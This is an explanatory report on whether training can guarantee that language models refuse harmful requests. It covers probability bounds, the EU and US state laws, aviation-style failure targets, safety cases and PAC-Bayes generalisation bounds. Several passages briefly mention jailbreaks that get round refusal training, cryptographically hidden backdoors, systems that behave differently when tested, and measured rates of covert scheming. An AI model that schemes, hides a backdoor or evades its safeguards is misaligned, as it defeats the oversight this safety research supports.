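# Can training on data guarantee that a language model will refuse harmful requests?

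## What a guarantee of refusal has to state

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions, and turn down some requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or for an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. Developers do this by showing the model examples of good answers, telling it which of two answers people prefer, or rewarding some of its answers over others. In this report, data-based alignment means any of these methods. A refusal is any answer, however worded, that withholds the harmful content requested.

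A guarantee is a proved statement that bounds a system's failures under stated assumptions. A certificate is the checkable result of applying a guarantee to a particular model, prompt or system. Whether data-based alignment can guarantee refusal depends a good deal on which guarantee is meant.

### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

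$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \Pr(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A language model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible answers as a tree with one branch per token at every step. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers would give the exact chance that the prompt produces harm. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of up to 128 tokens (the limit in the paper's experiments), the tree has about $10^{601}$ leaves, which is too many to check.

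Softmax gives token $v$, with score $s(v)$, the probability

$$q(v) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s(u)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more random as it rises. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, with scores 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 these become probabilities of roughly 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At temperature 0.2 token *c* drops to about three in ten million. It never gets to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. (Rounding inside a computer can produce a zero, but only for scores that are extremely far behind.) A product of positive numbers is positive too, so under plain softmax sampling every string of tokens within the length limit is a possible answer to every prompt. That includes the harmful ones.

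Other ways of drawing the token give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, which is *a* in the toy case. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $k = 2$ or $p = 0.9$, token *c* is removed, so no answer can contain it at that point. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that top-p can remove words with a probability of up to $1-p$. With $p = 0.95$, that is up to 0.05, which is high for one word among 50,000.

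These zeros do not make a model safe. They hold for one prompt, and a slightly different wording changes the scores and which tokens are kept. They also apply to whatever tokens the model ranks low, harmful or not. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues found an odd, improbable token that was still among the top ten, and a harmful answer followed once the program drew it. Greedy decoding leaves a single answer per prompt, and sometimes that answer is harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found this for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests put to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

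### How training moves probability towards refusals

Before any alignment, a language model just continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The classic remedy is the three-step training procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT.

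In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of each token of the answer given the tokens before it. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests paired with answers like "Sorry, I can't help with that".

The other two steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Training then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, the objective also charges a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the one from which fine-tuning started:

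$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, works directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the model currently has the two in the wrong order. Their derivation also shows that the exact optimum of the penalised objective multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a nonzero factor, so harmful answers that were possible stay possible.

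All three methods shift probability from some answers to others. When the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, refusals become more likely, often much more likely. But training does this by changing the model's scores, and softmax turns any finite scores into positive probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues therefore start from the premise that alignment leaves a small but non-zero chance of harm.

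### What the statement has to fix

A guarantee of refusal has to specify the requests it covers, what counts as harm, the failure probability, the confidence level, the threat model and the exact system.

The requests may be a single prompt, a set of prompts, or a prompt distribution, meaning the assumed source of test or deployment prompts. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the ideal as a model that refuses every input in the harmful set and helpfully answers every input in the benign set. A system that refuses everything satisfies any guarantee of refusal, so a useful guarantee must also specify how the model handles ordinary requests.

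A guarantee of refusal has to specify a harm judge, which is the person, rule or classifier that labels an answer harmful or harmless. A list of forbidden words is enough for the mathematics, and Nazeri and colleagues use one with three chemical names in it. The resulting bound applies to the judge's labels, including any that are wrong. Even with a good judge, the guarantee has to specify whether borderline answers count as harmful. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorted the answers of Llama 3.1 8B to 876 harmful prompts into refusals (83.1%), partial answers with caveats (10.9%) and full compliance (5.9%). The model's failure rate is about 17% if partial answers count as harmful and about 6% if they don't.

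The failure probability is the chance that the system gives a harmful answer, and the guarantee must specify what that chance is taken over: the random draw of tokens, the choice of prompt, or both. People confuse this probability with the confidence level, which describes the testing procedure rather than the system. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, gives the example specification that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. The tester cannot observe this probability, so they draw independent prompts, count the safe responses and compute an interval by a standard method (Clopper–Pearson). At 95% confidence, at least 95 in 100 repetitions of the whole test would yield an interval that contains the true value. A bound computed by adding up exact probabilities in the tree needs no confidence level, because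 it involves no sampling.

A threat model sets out what an adversary may do. Without one, a bound on failures covers only people who ask in the expected way. The certificate in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) covers attackers who add a string of characters to a harmful prompt to get past the model's training, when the defence randomly scrambles part of the incoming text. It assumes that scrambling at least $k$ characters of the attacker's string makes the attack fail with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. It doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases the request in plain English, because that attack has no such string to scramble.

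A guarantee also has to specify the whole system it covers, not only the model's weights. For one prompt about explosives put to Llama 3.2 3B, Nazeri and colleagues proved that the harm probability is at least $4 \times 10^{-19}$ at temperature 0.2 and at least $6 \times 10^{-7}$ at temperature 0.8. These lower bounds come from a limited search, so the true values may be closer together or further apart, but a certificate for one temperature clearly should not be applied to another. The system prompt (instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text) also changes the distribution of outputs. So does a filter that blocks suspicious prompts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) computed certificates for three such filters and found their coverage highly sensitive to the filter's threshold, so the guarantee has to state that too. Each new round of training makes a new system, and Lambert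 describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many such rounds.

### Four claims that sound alike

With those six things in hand, "the model refuses harmful requests" can mean at least four different things.

- The universal claim: for every harmful prompt, every answer the system can give is safe.
- The per-prompt claim: for one given prompt $x$, the failure probability $f(x)$ is at most $p$, where the chance is over the draw of tokens.
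- The average claim: for prompts from a distribution $D$, the average of $f(x)$ is at most $p$, where the chance is over both the prompt and the tokens.
- The neighbourhood claim: the system catches every prompt within a set distance of a known harmful one, for instance every version with up to three words changed.

Under plain softmax sampling with no filter, the universal claim is false for any model, however well trained, if a harmful answer can fit within the length limit. Nazeri and colleagues work on the per-prompt claim, and the example from *Lumos* is an average claim.

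Suppose, to make the differences concrete, that a chatbot's users send it 10,000 different harmful requests, all equally often. For 9,991 of them the failure probability is 0.0001. The remaining nine are each one word away from a request in the larger group, and for some reason of the training data that word matters: on these the model hands over the harmful content 99% of the time. The average failure probability is

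$$\frac{9{,}991 \times 0.0001 + 9 \times 0.99}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00099$$

The developer can truthfully state that the model refuses 99.9% of the time, so the average claim holds with $p = 0.001$. The per-prompt claim with the same $p$ fails badly for each of the nine, and the neighbourhood claim fails at a distance of one word. The universal claim fails for every request, since the model fails to refuse even the other requests once in 10,000 tries.

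A different model that failed on every request with probability 0.00099 would have the same average failure rate, but it would satisfy the per-prompt claim for every prompt. An average of 0.001 can mean that a tenth of all requests fail 1% of the time, or that one request in a thousand always fails. The difference matters most when someone is looking for weak spots, because an attacker who learns of one of the nine requests will send that one instead of drawing from $D$. Even without attackers, if a news story makes the nine requests popular enough to be a tenth of harmful traffic, the average failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%, though the model hasn't changed.

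### The measured refusal rate

Developers usually publish a measured refusal rate, the share of test prompts that the model refused, which is none of the four claims. The rate may be an accurate record of the test, but a guarantee would have to be inferred from it. A tester who sends the invented chatbot 1,000 randomly drawn requests, once each, has a 37% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a refusal rate of 100%.

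Real models show the same gap. Angell and colleagues gave their 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to trick them. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 random samples per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Some of that increase comes from the switch from greedy to random sampling. Counting one harmful answer in 10,000 as a failure is a severe standard, but it is relevant for a system that answers millions of people.

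A prompt's label can change between runs even without random sampling. Across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, Larsen found that between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where decoding is greedy and the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% still changed. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the judge.

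A tester who infers the average claim from a measured rate has to state that the prompts were drawn independently from a stated distribution, that the tested system is the deployed one, and that the judge's labels are the ones that matter. The tester also has to choose a confidence level. The first condition is often missing. Larsen's 876 prompts come from two public benchmarks that researchers assembled to cover kinds of harm, and there is no particular reason to think that users of any deployed chatbot make those kinds of requests in the same proportions.

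## What regulators, standards and safety researchers ask for

The European Union and three American states regulate the developers of the largest models. Their rules require testing, planning, disclosure and, in Illinois, outside audits. The EU and California rules do not set a numerical limit on how often a model may fail to refuse harmful requests, or require proof that it will refuse them. New York and Illinois follow California's template and appear to set no such limit either. Aviation and industrial machinery do have numerical targets for failure, and some researchers want AI regulators to adopt something similar.

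### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, has applied to these providers since 2 August 2025. It requires them to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The article contains nothing specific about refusals.

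Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and those who don't follow it must show compliance in another adequate way. The Code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a failure to refuse matters under the Code mainly when it could contribute to a risk of that scale.

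For each risk, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words. The Code's examples include the score "moderate", the pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a grid of percentages and euros with placeholders for the figures ("X-Y%"). The signatory then defines its own risk tiers, mostly based on the model's capabilities, adds a safety margin, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't acceptable, the signatory has to withhold or restrict the model, add mitigations and repeat the assessment.

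Training a model to refuse certain requests is one of the Code's eight examples of a safety mitigation. Another is "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". A signatory may use either, both or neither. Its mitigations must be robust enough to withstand jailbreaking (prompts that get around the model's training) and fine-tuning attacks (further training that removes the refusals), but the Code sets no numerical threshold for that robustness.

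Signatories do have to write down much of what a guarantee of refusal would need to specify. Their report to the EU's AI Office lists the topics on which they intend the model to refuse, includes the system prompt, and describes the versions on the market. It also sets out the foreseeable conditions under which their argument that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold. If further training materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies, they have to update the report. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, enough to show what a test looked like but far too few to learn anything about rare failures. A developer could report all of this without establishing an upper limit on the probability that the model fails to refuse.

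### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, the act covers developers of models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations, and use third parties to assess whether the mitigations work. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The developers choose the thresholds, and none of these duties sets a maximum failure rate. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly describes the approach as "very light-touch" and reliant on transparency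 to ensure safety.

SB 53 also counts only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from another source. A chatbot that gives out an explosives recipe anyone can find on an ordinary website would fail a refusal test, but the recipe would not count towards catastrophic risk under SB 53.

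One provision bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives a company some reason not to advertise a guarantee it can't support, though it doesn't require the company to have one.

New York's version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended the act to align it more closely with California law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies that only build applications on someone else's model do not count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for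 Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These companies can change how often the model refuses by writing their own system prompt, and they do not have to publish a transparency report.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but it also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

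*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the auditor's job as examining whether the developer complies with the act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes the developer's duties, which include keeping a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and publishing summaries of the assessments. An auditor could therefore establish that a developer ran the tests it reported. That would help anyone who now has to take a refusal rate on trust, but even an honestly reported refusal rate is a measurement, not a guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests.

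Developers can address several of these laws in one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices match both SB 53 and the European Code. It is still based on OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which sets out the risks the company considers most serious and how it manages them.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) surveyed the rules in the EU, China and the United States and found that no major framework specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms. The survey predates the Illinois law, but the published summaries of that law don't suggest a different conclusion.

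### Targets for aircraft and machinery

For decades, aviation has required that a safety-critical function such as flight control fail catastrophically with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, a figure that Levy and Perl take as their model. That is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No manufacturer test-flies an aircraft for that long, so tests provide only part of the evidence that a design meets this target. Under the ARP 4754 guideline, engineers work out how critical each aircraft function is, which determines the failure probability it has to meet. A separate standard, DO-178, requires them to keep a traceable record of how they developed and checked the software.

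IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels. Each level has one range for functions needed at most once a year, such as a valve that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the pressure gets too high, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Integrity level | Rarely used: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Often used: dangerous failures per hour |
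|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

If each harmful request counts as a demand and each harmful answer as a failure, the per-hour column is the relevant one for a popular chatbot, which may receive thousands of such requests every hour. The per-demand column would put Llama 3.1 8B, which fully complied with 5.9% of Larsen's harmful prompts, in the band for level 1, but that column is for functions that face a demand once a year or less. To use the per-hour column, someone has to decide whose hours to count.

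Suppose that two million people are using a chatbot at any moment, that each sends 20 requests an hour, and that one request in 10,000 is harmful. A single user then sends 0.002 harmful requests per hour on average, and the whole service receives 4,000. A target of $10^{-9}$ harmful answers per user-hour allows a failure probability of

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.002} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

per harmful request. The same target per hour of the whole service allows

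$$\frac{10^{-9}}{4{,}000} = 2.5 \times 10^{-13}$$

which is two million times stricter. The user-hour is probably closer to the aviation unit, since a flight hour belongs to one aircraft and not to the whole fleet. Either way, a model with Llama's 5.9% would give more than 200 harmful answers an hour across the service.

Even in the same units, the figures don't mean the same thing. The aviation target is for failures that could destroy an aircraft, while most harmful answers injure nobody and a few could contribute to something terrible. Levy and Perl also note that aviation treats failures as natural, random events, not as the work of an adversary. A person who gets a refusal from a language model can reword the request and try again.

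### A proposal to set a number for AI

Levy and Perl, both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to apply the aviation arrangement to AI, partly because refusals are so unstable. They cite a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that minor changes to a prompt's formatting make leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5–20%. If that is right, a regulator can learn little from a good benchmark score about how a model will respond to wordings the benchmark leaves out.

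Under Levy and Perl's framework, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ before any testing. It also sets a perturbation domain $\varepsilon$, the range of input variation the system must handle, which might be glare and scratches for a camera or formatting and phrasing for a chatbot. They compare choosing $\delta$ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility and engineering alone can't determine how many. The developer then tests the system and receives a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure probability is no higher than $\delta$.

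The test uses two statistical tools that Levy developed with colleagues. The first, RoMA, examines one input at a time. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, all within $\varepsilon$, runs each through the network, and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), RoMA fits the curve and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold at which the wrong answer counts as a failure. If they don't, RoMA rescales them and checks again. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for randomly selected inputs from one category, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one.

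The tool's estimates of failures too rare to appear in the sample depend heavily on the fitted normal curve. A probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to a point about six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size has no data. The samples can fit the curve well near the mean even if the true distribution departs from it that far out.

Levy and Perl's evidence comes from much more frequent failures. On a 300-neuron network for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of an exact count. For character-level noise in text, where the normality check often fails for language models, it estimated robustness in two cases at 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. Those are good estimates of a failure rate near 6%, but the first is off by 0.17 percentage points, which is more than a million times larger than $10^{-9}$.

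Levy and Perl's worked example is a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. The authority sets $\delta = 10^{-9}$ per operational hour and divides it among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. The developer samples images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, alters them and runs gRoMA. Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate. They describe the example as a structured proof of concept and leave certification of a deployed system to future work.

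The case as described would be hard to finish. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence would take about $2 \times 10^{18}$ sampled images. The units also don't match, because gRoMA estimates a probability per altered image while the target is per hour, and there is no figure for how many images the camera processes in an hour.

The certificate lapses when the developer materially updates the system or the conditions of use change. The system then has to undergo the same sampling test again, with the same $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, which a third party can run without access to the model's weights. Developers retrain chatbots often, so re-certification would be frequent.

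Applying the scheme to refusals raises further problems. RoMA needs a fixed set of labels with a confidence for each, but a chatbot produces free text that a harm judge would first have to sort. gRoMA scores only inputs that the network handled correctly before they were altered, so it would measure how stable the model's existing refusals are and leave out the harmful requests that the model already answers. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate's scope and list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. The division of labour still seems worth keeping, because a developer who picks the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results can always pass.

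### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to aircraft, cars and healthcare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

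A safety case for refusals might begin with the claim that a model will not give users meaningful help with chemical weapons. Narrower claims would support it, such as that training makes the model refuse, that a filter catches most of what gets past the training, and that staff notice and block people who keep trying. Each claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. One branch could contain a proved bound and others test results and expert judgement, so a safety case can use a guarantee without requiring one.

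Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the method. Safety engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. AI developers tend to write theirs at the end, for the decision to deploy, and argue essentially that testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe, Feakins and colleagues argue, because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They also criticise how particular arguments are built. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

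They propose instead that developers identify hazards early, remove the ones they can, reduce the rest, and record what risk remains and who accepted it. Their example is dangerous knowledge about weapons, which a model learns from its original training data. That data is too large to clean completely. RLHF makes the model less likely to share the knowledge, but it works imperfectly. The developer therefore adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then either accepts it or pays for more protection.

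This would show a regulator much more about how the developer made its choices than a refusal rate does, but it does less to establish how often the finished model fails. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used deliberative alignment to cut scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) from over 10% to under 1%. Those rates were measured in tests, which may not resemble real use. To decide when to stop adding protections, they recommend the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which developers weigh the cost of further protection against the benefit. The principle doesn't supply a number, but they do suggest that AI standards could develop something like integrity levels for particular hazards.

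Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases are bad for how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long called this problem "paper safety", where someone writes a document to approve a decision already made. They recommend collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about evidence, but it is less convincing about motivation, since a company that wants to release a model can also spend two years building a case for the conclusion it prefers. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the case would probably help more than starting to collect evidence earlier.

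### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for considerably more. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. They define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world;
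- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a probabilistic bound to show that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

This paper describes the central aim as "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", a phrase that also appears in the European Code's list of optional mitigations.

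Dalrymple and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on tests. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. And every inference from a test assumes that deployment will resemble the test. That assumption may fail over time or because the system can tell when someone is testing it. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as an example of what theory can add. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the underlying mechanics better.

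They also describe how engineers can combine bounds on separate components. If a model fails on 1% of harmful requests, a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, and the two fail independently, then both fail on one harmful request in 10,000. If the failures aren't independent, for example because the same strange wording gets past both the model and the filter, the combined failure rate could be as high as 1%.

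For refusals, some of the three components are harder to produce than others. A specification can be as simple as a list of forbidden words, which is easy to check but also easy to get around by paraphrasing. A specification closer to what people care about would have to define harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise. The world model is harder still, because whether an answer about pathogens causes harm depends on who reads it, what they already know, and what equipment they have. The definition requires the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. If the world model leaves out something important, the system may be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

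Other researchers doubt that verification can work at this scale. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as specified) to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, because engineers have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for much more modest software. Levy and Perl note that exact verification of a neural network's properties is NP-complete, so in practice the known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. They put the limit at a few thousand neurons. Some questions about a program's behaviour are also undecidable, which means no general procedure can answer them.

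The definition already allows for some of this. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification instead of a proof that covers every input. When the verifier cannot establish such a bound, they accept an estimate of it that converges on the right value as the verifier gets more computing power. They allow several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, when people cannot agree on one. The guarantee can also apply to a system that surrounds the AI with other software and hardware, so the verifier may not need to analyse the whole neural network.

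The probabilistic bound seems the most promising of these concessions for refusals, because plain softmax sampling already rules out an absolute guarantee. With the converging estimate, a developer who stops the computation at any point has no bound to report unless the verifier can also show how far the estimate might be from its final value.

The table below compares these requirements and proposals.

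| Who asks | Evidence they ask for | Numerical limit on failures | Proof or proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evaluations, adversarial tests, risk estimates in numbers or words, a report to the AI Office | None | Optional |
| California (SB 53) | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | None | Not required |
| New York (RAISE Act) | A transparency report, on a template close to California's | Apparently none | Apparently not required |
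| Illinois (SB 315) | The same template, with an annual independent audit from 2028 | Apparently none | Apparently not required |
| Aviation | Analysis of each function, traceable software development, tests | $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for catastrophic failures | Not required for the whole aircraft |
| IEC 61508 | A risk assessment and an integrity level for each safety function | Ranges per demand or per hour | Not required for every system |
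| Levy and Perl | Random sampling within a stated range of inputs | A public authority sets it | Statistical bound, if the assumptions hold |
| *Safety cases for frontier AI* | An argument with evidence that the system is safe enough | None fixed | Optional |
| Feakins and colleagues | A safety case that developers maintain from design to retirement | None fixed; they suggest standards similar to integrity levels | Optional |
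| Dalrymple and colleagues | A world model, a safety specification and a verifier | Society sets it, ideally by collective deliberation | Required, though a converging estimate may count |

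## What fine-tuning on examples proves about new requests

Developers who train a model to refuse already have thousands of harmful requests paired with good answers, so a proved bound on failures that needed only those examples would take little extra work. Generalisation theory, the part of statistics that relates performance on training data to performance on new data, can provide such a bound, but for a language model it is usually too weak to be useful. There is also an exact formula for the best model that the RLHF objective allows, which shows how rare harmful answers could become with perfect training.

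### Low training loss

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the training loss, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to the answers in the examples. If the examples are 100,000 harmful requests with refusals, a program could reach zero loss by storing them and giving the stored refusal whenever a user types one of those requests exactly. The same program could comply with every other request, including every new harmful one. Language models generalise far better than that, but a low training loss doesn't prove it, because this program's loss is also low.

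DPO's loss doesn't directly measure refusal, even on the training examples. Suppose the reference model gives a certain refusal 1% of the time and a certain harmful answer 50% of the time, and training changes these to 10% and 40%. DPO compares each probability with its starting value. The refusal is now ten times as likely and the harmful answer is less likely, so DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered and the loss falls (from 0.69 to 0.57 with $\beta = 0.1$). The model still gives the harmful answer four times as often as the refusal.

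To bound failures on new requests, the developer therefore has to count harmful answers and account for how they chose the model. Training selects a model because it does well on these particular examples, so they aren't a fair test of it. If the developer had chosen the model before looking at the examples, 100,000 independent examples would be a fair test. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true failure rate would be at most 0.4 percentage points above the measured one, at 95% confidence. (Bounds from fresh test data rest on the same reasoning.) The simplest way to get a valid bound after training is to make it hold for every model that training could have produced. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, which raises the margin from 0.004 to about 666. Since a failure rate can't exceed 1, this bound gives no information.

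### A PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") charge less for models that the developer considered likely in advance. Before looking at the examples, the developer fixes a probability distribution over possible models, usually concentrated around the reference model. A second distribution describes the outcome of training. A standard form of the bound states that, with confidence level $1-\alpha$,

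$$L(Q) \le \hat{L}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\alpha}}{2n}}$$

where

- $P$ is the prior, the distribution over models that the developer fixes in advance;
- $Q$ is the posterior, the distribution over models after training, which can put all its weight on one model if the set of possible models is finite;
- $L(Q)$ is the failure probability on a new request, for a model drawn from $Q$;
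- $\hat{L}(Q)$ is the average failure rate of such a model on the training examples;
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits);
- $n$ is the number of training examples;
- $\alpha$ is the chance of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the bound is wrong.

This form follows from a tighter bound that *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses to certify harm judges. It holds for all posteriors $Q$ at once, so the developer can choose $Q$ after seeing the data, using any training method.

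Take a divergence of 10,000 nats, 100,000 independent examples and $\alpha = 0.05$. The logarithm comes to 9.1, and the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 + 9.1}{2 \times 100{,}000}} \approx 0.224$$

Even if the model never failed in training, the bound allows it to fail on 22.4% of new requests. The tighter bound does better when there are no training failures. It then simplifies to

$$L(Q) \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{10{,}009.1}{100{,}000}\right) \approx 0.095$$

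which is about 10%, or roughly the divergence divided by the number of examples. A model could comply more often than Llama 3.1 8B did in Larsen's test (5.9%) and still satisfy either bound.

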